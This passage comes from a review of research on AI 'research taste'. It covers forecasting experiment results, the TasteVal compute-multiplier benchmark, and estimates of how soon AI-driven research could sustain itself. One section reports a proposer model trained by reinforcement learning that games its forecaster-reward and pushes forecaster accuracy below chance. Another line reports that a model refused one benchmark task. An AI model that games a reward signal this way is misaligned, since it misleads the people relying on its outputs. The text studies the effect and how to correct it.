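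TasteVal tests old and new models on the same questions, so its trend is the best evidence of progress. At an improvement of 0.05 a year, GPT-4 Turbo would have started at about 0.53, slightly better than a forecast that repeats the best score so far, and the latest models are at about 0.41. Forecasting has clearly improved, but less abruptly than a jump from guessing to explaining half the variance suggests. Bansal and colleagues have released their dataset of 288 ideas and results, so anyone who still has access to o3 or GPT-4.1 could find out how much of that jump is due to the models.

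## How much research speeds up when forecasts choose the experiments

A researcher with more ideas than she has compute to test can rank them by forecast and run only those at the top. Her gain depends on how accurate the forecasts are, how many ideas she has and how much they differ in value. If quality and forecasts follow a bell curve, she can convert pairwise accuracy into an expected gain, and into the number *T* that the best-of-*T* simulation uses for taste. In 2026 several teams also measured the gain directly, by letting a forecaster decide which programs a research agent runs. Two of them report that the agent reached a given score sooner, with speedups of 1.6 times and six times.

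### From accuracy to a better choice

Let each idea have a true quality and a forecast, both in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation of ρ between them. The forecaster gets a pair right if the idea with the higher forecast also has the higher quality, which means that the difference in forecasts and the difference in quality have the same sign. These two differences also have a correlation of ρ. If everything follows a bell curve, the probability that their signs agree is

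pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

and solving for ρ gives

ρ = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

Now the researcher forecasts *n* ideas and runs the one at the top. By the rule from Bansal and colleagues, she gets on average a fraction ρ of the best idea's gain. The best of *n* ideas is on average *E*ₙ standard deviations above the mean (1.54 for ten ideas and 2.51 for a hundred), so

expected gain = ρ × *E*ₙ

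*T* is the number of random ideas a perfect judge would need to see to choose equally well. At an accuracy of 64.4%, ρ is 0.44 and the gain from ten ideas is 0.67 standard deviations. The best of two random ideas is 0.56 standard deviations above average and the best of three is 0.85, so by interpolation *T* is about 2.4.

| Pairwise accuracy | ρ | Gain from ten ideas | *T* with ten ideas | *T* with a hundred ideas |
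|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 64.4% | 0.44 | 0.67 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.15 | 4.9 | 21 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.54 | 10 | 100 |

The first accuracy is roughly what untuned models reached on pairs of machine learning solutions. The next two are the scores of Wen and colleagues' system on its small and large sets of research ideas. In the table, each represents the accuracy of a forecaster who answers each pair once.

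A forecaster with 60% accuracy who ranks ten ideas does slightly worse than a perfect judge who sees only two. Longer lists help a good forecaster far more than a poor one. Going from ten ideas to a hundred multiplies *T* by about 1.9 at 64.4% accuracy and by about 4.2 at 77%. Language models make long lists easy to produce, so a laboratory that uses them to generate ideas has more to gain from a better forecaster than a laboratory that generates ideas slowly.

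### Why accuracy alone does not fix the taste parameter

These numbers are illustrative and can't be used directly in a takeoff model, because the model's taste parameter compares a researcher with the median researcher, while *T* compares her with someone who picks blindly. If an AI system with 77% accuracy and a median researcher with 60% choose from the same ten ideas, and one standard deviation of quality doubles an idea's value, the AI's picks are typically 1.6 times as valuable as the researcher's. With the same accuracies, if they choose from a hundred ideas and one standard deviation quadruples the value, the AI's picks are typically 4.6 times as valuable. On the AI Futures Model's scale, where a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, the first figure is a little over one standard deviation above the median researcher and the second is beyond the 99.9th percentile.

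The value of ideas may not follow a bell curve. Suppose 99 out of a hundred ideas bring small gains of similar size, and one is worth a hundred times as much as any other. Only 2% of the possible pairs include this breakthrough. A forecaster who ranks the 99 ordinary ideas perfectly but puts the breakthrough last is right on 98% of pairs, yet her top pick is worth about a hundredth as much as the breakthrough. Another forecaster who always recognises the breakthrough but guesses on every other pair is right only 51% of the time, yet her top pick is the breakthrough. In a field with payoffs like these, a laboratory would want to know how often a forecaster puts the best idea near the top of her list, which pairwise accuracy hardly measures.

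The time an experiment takes matters too, since one that gains twice as much but takes four times as long gains half as much per hour. The simulation in *Pseudocode for the model* therefore ranks experiments by gain per unit of working time. If working times vary as much as gains do (on a log scale) and are unrelated to them, a forecaster who ignores time does much worse. Forecasts that have a correlation of 0.75 with the gains have a correlation of only 0.53 with gain per unit of time, and with ten ideas, her *T* falls from 4.9 to 2.9. If she knows exactly how long each experiment will take and accounts for it, her correlation rises to 0.88 and her *T* to about 7. Researchers can often estimate the length of a run quite well, so unequal working times may make choosing easier, provided the forecaster takes them into account.

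The formula also assumes that the ideas on the list, and the forecaster's errors about them, are independent. Ten variations on one learning-rate schedule share most of what makes them good or bad. If half of the variance in quality is common to the whole list, the researcher can only choose within the other half, and her gain shrinks by about 30% at the same accuracy within the list. Shared errors are a problem when she runs several ideas at once, because a forecaster who overrates one kind of change will fill every slot with it, and the runs will fail together. These errors also don't average out over months of consulting the same forecaster.

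### Picking three experiments out of sixteen

The data in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* can be used to check the formula. The researchers had already run every experiment, so they could replay the choice repeatedly. They split the test experiments for each set-up into pools of 16, had Claude Opus 5 choose three from each pool, and averaged the results over 200 random splits. As a control, they chose three at random. They measured regret, which is the gain lost by missing the best experiment in the pool.

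The table shows how much of the random chooser's regret the forecaster removed, first with only general knowledge and then with records of past experiments from the same set-up.

| Set-up | Rank correlation, no records | Regret removed, no records | Regret removed, with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with 100 million parameters | 0.62 | 79% | 95% |
| Diffusion language model | 0.46 | 71% | 96% |
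| Training on competition mathematics | 0.43 | 45% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 0.48 | 47% | 80% |
| Faster inference | 0.54 | 16% | 41% |

The bell-curve assumption works well for the small language model. By a rough calculation, a forecaster with a rank correlation of 0.62 who runs three ideas out of 16 should remove about 78% of the regret, and Claude Opus 5 removed 79%. In the inference set-up, where the task is to make a model generate text faster without losing quality, the same calculation gives about 70%, but the forecaster removed only 16%. It ranked the candidates fairly well overall but often missed the best ones. A simple method that averages the results of the most similar past experiments removed 62%.

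So even for real experiments of the kind a laboratory runs, a good overall correlation can be a poor guide to what the laboratory gains. The comparison favors forecasting in one respect, because the control chooses experiments at random. A researcher who skips the obviously bad ideas would also beat a random choice.

The team then tested a longer search on the small language model. In each of eight rounds, the forecaster chose three of 16 new ideas to run, for 24 experiments in total. Compared with starting without records, starting with records from the same set-up raised the best gain found by 15.8%, and records from other set-ups raised it by 11.6%. The forecaster was the same in every case, so these figures measure the value of the records, not of forecasting itself. They are much smaller than the effect on a single round, where records cut the remaining regret on this set-up by three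 quarters. A search that runs 24 experiments has many chances to find a good one, so each choice matters less.

### Forecasts inside a working agent

A research agent builds on its own results, so each choice of experiment affects which ideas come next, whereas in a replay the candidates are fixed. The usual agent in these tests writes a program for a machine learning task, runs it, reads the score and writes a modified version of the best program so far. With a forecaster, it writes several modified versions each time and runs only the one the forecaster rates best.

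The fullest test of this kind is in *AI Research Preference Models*, by Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026). Their agent had one graphics processor and 24 hours for each of 20 tasks taken from research papers, and they repeated every run ten times. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidates, and the forecaster compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament. The forecaster could read the code and the scores of earlier programs. The control picked a candidate at random. The agent and the forecaster used the same open model, Qwen3.6-27B, so no gain could come from using a stronger model to judge.

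The agent with the forecaster scored 0.711 and the control scored 0.684, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. The agent with the forecaster reached the control's final score in 14.9 hours instead of 24, a speedup of 1.6 times. The forecaster's running time, about 40 minutes per run, makes little difference. But the evidence for the improvement is not strong. A random run with the forecaster beat a random run without it 59% of the time, and the confidence interval has a lower bound of 50.7%.

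Foster and colleagues also measured how much perfect choices would improve the score. They ran all 15 candidates at every step, kept the one with the best validation score and counted only that run against the agent's budget. This agent scored 0.748, so the forecaster obtained about 42% of the available gain. We would expect a similar share from the derivation above, because three leading models were right on 65% to 67% of a separate set of 1,000 pairs, which corresponds to a ρ between 0.44 and 0.52. The agreement may be partly luck, since the agent used a smaller model and its final score is not a simple sum of the quality of its choices.

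The upper limit on the gain from selection matters more for a takeoff model. Choosing the best of 15 candidates at every step for 24 hours raised the score by less than a tenth. The same model produced all the candidates by modifying the same program, and even perfect selection can only choose among the ideas proposed.

In a second version, the forecaster could run small trials for five minutes before each choice, such as training on part of the data or for fewer passes. On the separate set of pairs, this raised accuracy to 78.5%, and four-hour trials raised it only a little further, to 84%. When the agent used this version, the trials took up part of its 24 hours, so progress was slow at first, but the final score was 0.729. A few minutes of experiment improved accuracy more than combining three of the best models available, which reached 69%. Small pilot runs are therefore an alternative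 to forecasting from a description, as full experiments are.

### A sixfold speedup from modest accuracy

ForeAgent, the agent in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, writes ten candidates at a time and runs one. The forecaster compares them in pairs and gives each choice a confidence score, which has to pass a threshold of 0.7. The control was AIDE, the agent ForeAgent is built on, which runs what it writes. On five scientific tasks from past Kaggle competitions, ForeAgent matched AIDE's best performance in a sixth of the time, and the share of human competitors it beat was 6% higher.

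A sixfold speedup is surprising for a forecaster that is right on 61.5% of pairs, because with ten candidates that accuracy gives a *T* of only about 2. The way the team measured speed probably explains much of the difference. An agent's score usually rises quickly at first and then flattens out, so a slightly better agent passes the other's final score long before the end. In Foster and colleagues' test, a 4% higher score went with a 38% reduction in time. A flatter curve makes the speedup look larger, and a laboratory that wanted a much better result, rather than the same result sooner, would see a smaller speedup.

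The sample is also small, with five tasks and three runs of each. The standard version of DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the code for both agents, but ForeAgent also used a version that reasons at length to make its forecasts. Some of the gain may come simply from having a more careful model read the code.

An agent can't see the final test score, so even after running two programs it has to judge them by their scores on validation data. In the study, choosing the program with the higher validation score was correct for only 72.2% of pairs. That accuracy corresponds to a ρ of 0.64, compared with 0.35 for the forecaster. Under the bell-curve assumption, running only the forecaster's top choice out of ten gives about 55% of the gain from running all ten and keeping the one with the best validation score, with a tenth as many runs.

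The forecaster's accuracy fell from 61.3% with two solutions to 31.1% when it had to pick the best of five, mostly because there were more options. Guessing gets 50% with two options and 20% with five. A perfectly consistent forecaster with the same pairwise accuracy would find the best of five about a third of the time, only slightly more often than this one did. The researchers instead take the fall as a sign that the model can't keep its judgments consistent beyond two options.

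The model's accuracy also depended on the information it was given about the data. With the code alone, it was right on 56.7% of pairs. Adding a written analysis of the dataset, with warnings about problems such as a rare class, raised this to 61.3%. An analysis of the wrong dataset had no effect, so the gain came from the content of the analysis and not just from a longer prompt.

### Avoiding runs that fail

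Many of the programs an agent writes never finish running. Of the half a million runs that *MLE-World* collected from agents on 17 Kaggle tasks, 52% crashed and another 7% ran out of time. A forecaster can save a lot of compute by predicting these failures, even if it can't tell which ideas are good.

*MLE-World* trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, to predict everything a program would print, including error messages, training logs and the validation score. On 1,700 new programs for the same tasks as in training, its predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time, as judged by another language model. The best model without this training, a much larger one from DeepSeek, matched 41.1%. Copying the output of the most similar program in the training data matched only 28%, so the small model was doing more than looking up similar programs. It recognised every syntax error but got fewer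 than half of the timeouts right.

Much of its advantage comes from having been trained on the same tasks. On three tasks left out of training, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, while the DeepSeek model's was 42.1%. A laboratory starting on a new problem would likewise have no records of that problem to train on until it had collected its own.

The researchers then used the predictions in an agent based on AIDE. At each step, the agent wrote four candidates and ran one. The researchers tried five ways of using the predicted outputs to choose or improve a candidate. They ran each version three times on each task, with 12 hours per run, and scored the agent by its percentile on the competition's leaderboard.

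| Way of using the predictions | Percentile | Runs with a valid submission | Hours spent running programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain AIDE) | 45.4 | 84% | 9.9 |
| Compare candidates two at a time | 47.1 | 90% | 7.8 |
| Combine candidates into a new program | 47.5 | 100% | 7.9 |
| Run the highest predicted score | 50.2 | 94% | 8.9 |
| Revise using predicted errors and scores | 51.3 | 100% | 8.3 |
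| Predicted score plus a bonus for uncertainty | 52.1 | 98% | 8.9 |

All five did better than the plain agent, though for most of them the difference is less than twice its standard error. Judging by the third column, they seem to have improved mainly by producing a valid submission more often. If a run without a valid submission counts as zero, as it does in the paper's plot of scores over time, the plain agent averaged about 54 on its valid runs, and none of the five versions did better than that on its own valid runs. Those runs may have been on easier tasks, so the comparison isn't exact. Failing less often is useful, but in a takeoff model it would count as better coding rather than better taste.

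A more tightly controlled test had the agent take a single step from the same starting point with and without the predicted outputs. It covered three of the five methods and used 150 situations from earlier searches. When the agent could read the predicted outputs and not only the code, the average result of combining candidates into a new program rose from the 14th percentile to the 20.6th. Revising one candidate several times improved from 10.4 to 15.3, and comparing candidates in pairs improved least, from 13.0 to 15.4. The predictions helped more when the agent used them to write a better program than when it only chose between programs.

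An agent that always runs the idea with the highest forecast may never test an unusual idea that its model underrates, so the mistake goes uncorrected. The bonus for uncertainty addresses this by favouring candidates whose forecasts are less certain. In a separate comparison on improving working programs, the agent reached an average percentile of 45.4 with a bonus and 38.6 without one. The bonus mostly reflects uncertainty about whether the program will crash, which is only a rough stand-in for uncertainty about how good the idea is.

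When the model's confidence was high, the agent accepted its prediction without running the program, but it always ran a program whose predicted score was a new best. This cut the time spent on real runs by a further 30% to 40%, with little change in the results. The best version, which revised programs using predicted errors, reached the 55.4th percentile with 5.7 hours of real runs, while the plain agent reached the 45.4th percentile with 9.9 hours. These figures exclude the roughly 500,000 earlier runs that supplied the training data, so the method saves compute overall only for a laboratory that already has such records or will work on the same tasks for a long time.

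### Training a model to propose better experiments

Selecting ideas by forecast can only find the best one on the list, but developers can also improve the list by using forecasts to train the model that proposes the ideas. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with reinforcement learning in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. Their model, based on Qwen3.8-27B, proposes a change to the way a small language model is trained. Its reward is the improvement that GPT-6 Sol forecasts after reading records of real experiments.

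Real experiments would have been far too expensive as a source of rewards. The team estimates that a typical training run of this kind must score 25,600 proposals. Running an experiment for each one, at 45 processor-hours apiece, would take more than a million processor-hours and cost over $16 million. With forecasts as rewards, 200 real experiments were enough, half to supply the forecaster's first records and half run during training.

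The trained model was tested on new situations, and every proposal was actually run. For language models that predict one word after another, the gains are reductions in bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| Proposer | Average gain | Best of four proposals | Harmful proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −0.0079 | 0.0114 | 70% |
| Same, with 300 past results to read | 0.0040 | 0.0165 | 41% |
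| GPT-6 Sol | 0.0065 | 0.0088 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol, with 300 past results to read | 0.0062 | 0.0113 | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on forecasts | 0.0171 | 0.0234 | 39% |

As controls without a forecaster, the team trained the same model directly on the 300 past experiments, or on only the successful ones. Its average proposal was worse than before training in the first case and worse still in the second. A few hundred results are too few for a model to learn from by imitation, but a forecaster can use them to judge thousands of new proposals.

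An average proposal from the trained model was better than the one a perfect judge would pick from four of the untrained model's. If the quality of the untrained model's proposals follows a bell curve, the judge would need about seven to choose from to match the trained model's average. This supports treating the ability to generate good ideas as a separate part of taste. A forecaster that only ranks other people's ideas would not show this ability, although forecasts helped to create it here.

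The saving in money is less impressive. Collecting the data cost $40,100, a third less than the $60,000 for the 300 experiments that the other models read, but reinforcement learning brought the total to $56,100, which is only 6% less. Since the two approaches cost about the same, it is better to compare their results. The trained model's proposals gained nearly three times as much as GPT-6 Sol's.

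The experiment also shows that a forecaster can become worse than guessing when a search relies on it for a long time. In one version, Lin and colleagues never updated the forecaster's records. It ordered 72% of pairs of new proposals correctly early in training but only 37% by the end, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A researcher who used a forecaster with 37% accuracy to choose from ten ideas would, on average, choose one 0.6 standard deviations worse than a random pick.

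The proposals had changed while the forecaster stayed the same. Reinforcement learning rewards proposals that the forecaster rates highly, so the proposer drifts towards ideas that the forecaster overrates. In one case, the forecaster predicted that a change of optimiser would help a small model called NanoChat, but it made the model worse. This change made up 30% of the training proposals for NanoChat at first and 79% by the middle of training.

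To remedy this, the team ran some of the proposals that the forecaster rated highest and added the real results to the forecaster's records. They did this three times in the main experiment, and the share of the harmful NanoChat change fell to 8% after the first round. Pairwise accuracy stayed above 60%, even when they extended training. With the same total of 200 real experiments, running top-rated proposals gave an average gain of 0.0171, compared with 0.0108 for running randomly chosen ones. Overestimating a top-rated proposal does the most damage because the proposer is about to produce more ideas like it.

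## Measuring taste by the compute it saves

A more direct way to measure experimental taste is to let a model direct a whole research project and see how much compute it needs to reach a given result. TasteVal, a benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, does this on eight machine learning tasks and gives human experts the same budget. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, has a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it matched the experts with less than half the compute on average. The benchmark's forecasting test uses four of the same tasks, so we can check whether scores on the two measures improved together.

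### Separating taste from programming

Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. The model under test reads the task, describes an experiment in words and interprets the result, but it can't write or run experiment code. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements the experiment and reports the numbers without suggesting what to try next. Human experts work through the same coding agent, which isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

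Each attempt has 40 hours on a single H100, a processor widely used for AI, and must finish within 120 hours of real time. Only the hours when the processor is busy count towards the 40, so a model can think at length between experiments without using up compute. It receives its scores on validation data, but the final result is its score on separate test data.

The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they didn't use. The researcher must select 500 million tokens of training text from about five billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed script then trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss across the languages, weighted equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. A simple first experiment gives every language an equal share, which repeats each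 Zulu page four or five times. A researcher with taste would have some idea of how many repeats are useful and how strictly to filter out spam when a language has so little text.

The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before they started, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The expert baseline for each task is the best attempt by any expert, usually the best of about three, while each model's result is an average over six attempts. This makes the baseline demanding but harder to use in a takeoff model, where the median researcher has a taste of 1. With about three experts per task, the data are weak evidence of where the median is or how widely researchers differ.

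The split between researcher and programmer could have put models at a disadvantage, because a researcher who never sees the code may miss useful details. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn also let Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its compute multiplier was 0.80 when it worked alone and 0.84 under the split, a difference well within the margin of error.

### A compute multiplier worked by hand

Suppose the best expert on the language task ends with a loss of 3.60 after 40 hours. In its first attempt, a model reaches 3.60 after 20 hours and eventually reaches 3.50. The comparison uses the final score of the weaker attempt, here the expert's 3.60. The expert needed the full 40 hours to reach it and the model needed 20, so the multiplier is 40/20 = 2.

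The model's second attempt ends at 3.80, which the expert reached after 10 hours, so the multiplier for this attempt is 10/40 = 0.25. The benchmark combines attempts with a geometric mean, √(2 × 0.25), or 0.71, so this model needs about 1.4 times the expert's compute. An ordinary average would have given 1.13 and made the model look better than the expert.

When two attempts end close together, a small difference in their final results can change the multiplier a lot, because the rule always counts the weaker one as having used its whole budget. When the model and the expert both stop improving after 20 hours, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2 if it ends very slightly ahead and 20/40 = 0.5 if it ends very slightly behind. Averaging over 48 attempts smooths out these jumps, but they still add noise for models near the expert's level.

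Direct comparison with the experts also fails for models much weaker or stronger than them. All attempts that end below the expert's first submission get the same multiplier, and improving further after passing the expert's best score does not raise a model's multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare older models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results to multipliers relative to the experts. For example, if a new model needs half as much compute as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 needs two-thirds as much as the experts, the new model has a multiplier of 3. The conversion is uncertain because the ratio between neighbouring reference points varies up to ninefold from task to task.

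### Two trends from the same runs

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released since 2023. They also calculated a performance multiplier, which ignores compute and measures only the final score, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1. The table lists some of the results in order of model release.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Performance multiplier |
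|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude from task to task. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but comparing it with the experts on the other seven gives almost the same result, 2.25. The trend is more reliable than any single value because an unusual task tends to move all the models' values in the same direction.

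Until December 2025, the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 that month, it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The recent estimate stays between 2.5 and 3.0 months when Jaffe and Sherburn vary the method, including when they drop the two newest models. The performance multiplier has no significant break in its trend and has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

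Both measures come from the same runs, and the relation between score and compute probably explains why only the compute multiplier accelerated. Across the 17 frontier models, each doubling of the compute multiplier goes with a rise of about 0.17 in the performance multiplier, and a straight line fits the data closely (R² of about 0.96). If the performance multiplier doubles every 14.6 months, it takes about 12 months to rise by 0.17 from GPT-4's level of 0.22, but only 3.3 months from the expert's level of 1. Steady percentage growth in the performance multiplier would therefore shorten the doubling time of the compute multiplier from about a year to about three months, without any sudden change in the models.

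The compute savings did grow faster, which matters to a laboratory limited by compute. But a smooth acceleration would fit the data nearly as well as a break at GPT-5.2, and it gives less reason to look for something special about the models released that winter.

### Forecasting error fell more slowly

Forecasting error on TasteVal has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If it had fallen by the same amount each time the compute multiplier doubled, about two-thirds of the improvement would have come after December 2025, at more than four times the earlier rate. Jaffe and Sherburn instead fit a single smooth curve to the forecasts, with an R² of 0.85. They do not report a test for a break in that curve, and with few models a modest acceleration could be hard to see.

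They also do not report whether the models that forecast better have higher compute multipliers. The correlation would be high even if forecasting had nothing to do with saving compute, because newer models are better at both. Comparing models from about the same time is more useful, and five of the models on TasteVal were also in Bansal and colleagues' test on Kaggle solutions.

| Model | R² of forecasts on Kaggle changes | Compute multiplier on TasteVal |
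|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 2.30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 1.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 1.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

The two tests rank the models in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 120. Forecasting looks like a good way to tell which of several models has better experimental taste, at a fraction of the cost. But the results mostly separate three strong models from two weaker ones, and many other difficult tests would also separate those groups. To show that forecasting measures taste in particular, a study would have to find that it predicts the compute multiplier better than a general measure of ability does.

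Forecasting is much less useful for measuring how fast taste improves. A given drop in error on this scale doesn't correspond to a fixed compute saving, so a drop from 0.46 to 0.41 can't be used in a takeoff model. Better forecasts also probably explain only part of the saving. If they helped only by letting a researcher skip experiments, skipping half would give a multiplier of 2 and skipping nine in ten would give 10. But the multiplier rose about 85-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, while models closed only about half the gap between a naive forecast and the noise floor.

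Some of the remaining improvement comes from persistence. Only 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved their test score after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 often got one solution to work and then spent the rest of the budget adjusting its settings. A model that forecasts single experiments well could still do this, because the forecasting test doesn't require it to propose the next idea.

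### Thinking longer and predicting first

Jaffe and Sherburn also varied how much a model reasoned while keeping its compute budget fixed. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 rose from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the highest. They then added a rule that, while an experiment was running, the model had to generate 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle.

Under this rule, Opus 5.0 often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result, and it listed the conditions for stopping the experiment early. It cancelled about 3.4 experiments per attempt, compared with about 1.3 at the highest ordinary setting. The human experts cancelled 5.4.

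On the six tasks, the longer-thinking version was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the ordinary version at its highest setting. The 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the longer thinking may have had no effect. If the 1.38 estimate is right, the gain equals 1.4 months of progress at the recent rate. The longer-thinking version cost 53% more.

This is the closest the benchmark comes to testing whether forecasting saves compute. The gain fits the idea that a researcher who predicts a result can recognise sooner that an experiment isn't working. But the rule also made the model search the literature more widely and spend more time on planning, and either could explain the gain. A cleaner experiment would have the model generate the same number of tokens in two groups of attempts but write predictions in only one.

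### Reasons the multiplier may not transfer

The tasks are easier to work on than most research at a leading laboratory. Scoring is accurate and usually takes under ten minutes, and no experiment needs more than one processor. Jaffe and Sherburn think this may make the multiplier too high. They also note that the benchmark doesn't test the choice of problem, and taste as a whole may improve more slowly than the part they measure.

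They also worry that the multiplier may mostly measure how quickly a model finds easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples and takes the low-hanging fruit. The tasks in TasteVal are new, so they have plenty of easy improvements left, and an expert working for 40 hours may not need much else.

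A project that people have already optimised for years is a harder test. METR measures progress on one such project, a public contest to train the small language model NanoGPT as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that each further one per cent of speed gained by humans cost about $2,500. AI agents had made only small contributions. Those agents were older than the best models in TasteVal, but the contrast suggests that a compute multiplier measured at the start of a project may not hold later.

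A multiplier of 2 on TasteVal means reaching the same score in half the time on one processor. A laboratory couldn't necessarily do the same work with half its processors, because researchers can't use the results of one experiment to choose another that runs at the same time. Jaffe and Sherburn expect the benefit of taste to grow faster when researchers run many experiments in parallel. If they are right, their doubling time is too long.

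They may have underestimated the models because of other limitations too. They made little effort to tune the set-up, and an attempt by Opus 5.5 costs $282, about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Laboratories may not yet be training their models directly for taste, and the trend could steepen if they start.

### A new growth rate for the AI Futures Model

Jaffe and Sherburn express their result as growth per unit of general ability so that it can be used in the AI Futures Model. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8), compared with every 15.7 points before. Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026 imply a doubling about every 8 points.

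Replacing his figure with theirs raises the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%. The median date for artificial superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability that it arrives before 2030 rises from 46% to 69%. This calculation uses only the growth rate, so the result doesn't depend on whether Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times as efficient as the experts.

It does depend on three assumptions:

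1. The recent rate continues for as long as the forecast runs.
2. The parts of taste that TasteVal doesn't measure improve just as fast.
3. Taste in frontier research improves at the same rate per ECI point as it does on eight small tasks.

Jaffe and Sherburn call the result a naive extrapolation and don't present it as a forecast.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the first assumption. A regression in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) implies that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. If the compute multiplier doubles every 4.6 points, it would double almost every time effective compute does. With the AI Futures Model's diminishing returns to experiment compute, this makes *m* (the doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute) about 0.64, about twice the median threshold β of 0.315.

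At the slow end of the interval, 8.8 points per doubling, *m* would be 0.33, barely above the threshold. At the rate from before December 2025, it would be 0.19, well below the threshold. The conclusion therefore depends on a trend that covers about nine months and 11 models. If the faster growth comes partly from the relation between score and compute, as the final scores suggest, there is less reason to expect the rate to stay the same. It could rise or fall as models surpass the experts.

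### When AI progress would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask a similar question with a simpler model, in which better AI speeds up research and faster research improves AI. Progress keeps accelerating without more staff or compute if

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

The first factor is the efficiency that a laboratory gains from more research effort. It is set to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third factor is 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points. For the product of the three to exceed 1, the second factor must exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154, so each ECI point must raise research effort by at least about 15%.

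Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no clear effect on engineers' productivity when it came out. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to be rising.

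In their model, better AI helps because each AI researcher does more useful work, and they leave research taste for later study. Jaffe and Sherburn add taste as a second benefit that makes each experiment more productive. A doubling every 4.6 points is a gain of 0.151 per point. Suppose that a laboratory has no human researchers and spends a share *s* of its budget on experiments and the rest on running AI researchers, whose output rises by γ per point. Progress then sustains itself if

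0.151 × *s* + γ × (1 − *s*) > 0.154

With an even split of the budget, γ must exceed 0.157. If experiments take 95% of the budget, a γ of 0.21 is enough. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so most of their range meets the condition. At 8.8 points per doubling, the slow end of the interval, an even split would require a γ of 0.23.

The calculation also assumes that γ doesn't already include taste. This is doubtful, since an AI researcher may be worth several weaker ones partly because it chooses better experiments. If so, the formula counts some of the benefit of taste twice.

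The absence of human researchers matters even more. If a third of the budget still pays for people, only values in the upper half of the range for γ are high enough, and none are if experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models and that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A laboratory with these proportions would spend about 60% of its budget on experiments and fall well short of the condition.

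Laboratories have since changed how they work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March, but that humans remained central. The median researcher there would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. If a team does as well with agents and 70% of its compute as it would with all its compute and no agents, the agents are worth a compute multiplier of about 1.4. Much of that value comes from faster coding, which TasteVal deliberately excludes.

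Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a later METR investigation at Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. This supports Cunningham and colleagues' view that the feedback is getting stronger. It can't confirm the TasteVal figures, because METR's estimate combines any speedup from faster coding with any from better choices of experiment.

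## What forecasting accuracy leaves out

A forecasting question supplies the experiment, the measure of success and often a list of alternatives. A researcher has to find all of these herself and then interpret the result. A model can therefore forecast well and still be poor at much of research taste. Several teams have tested the skills that forecasting leaves out, mostly on small samples.

### Coming up with ideas

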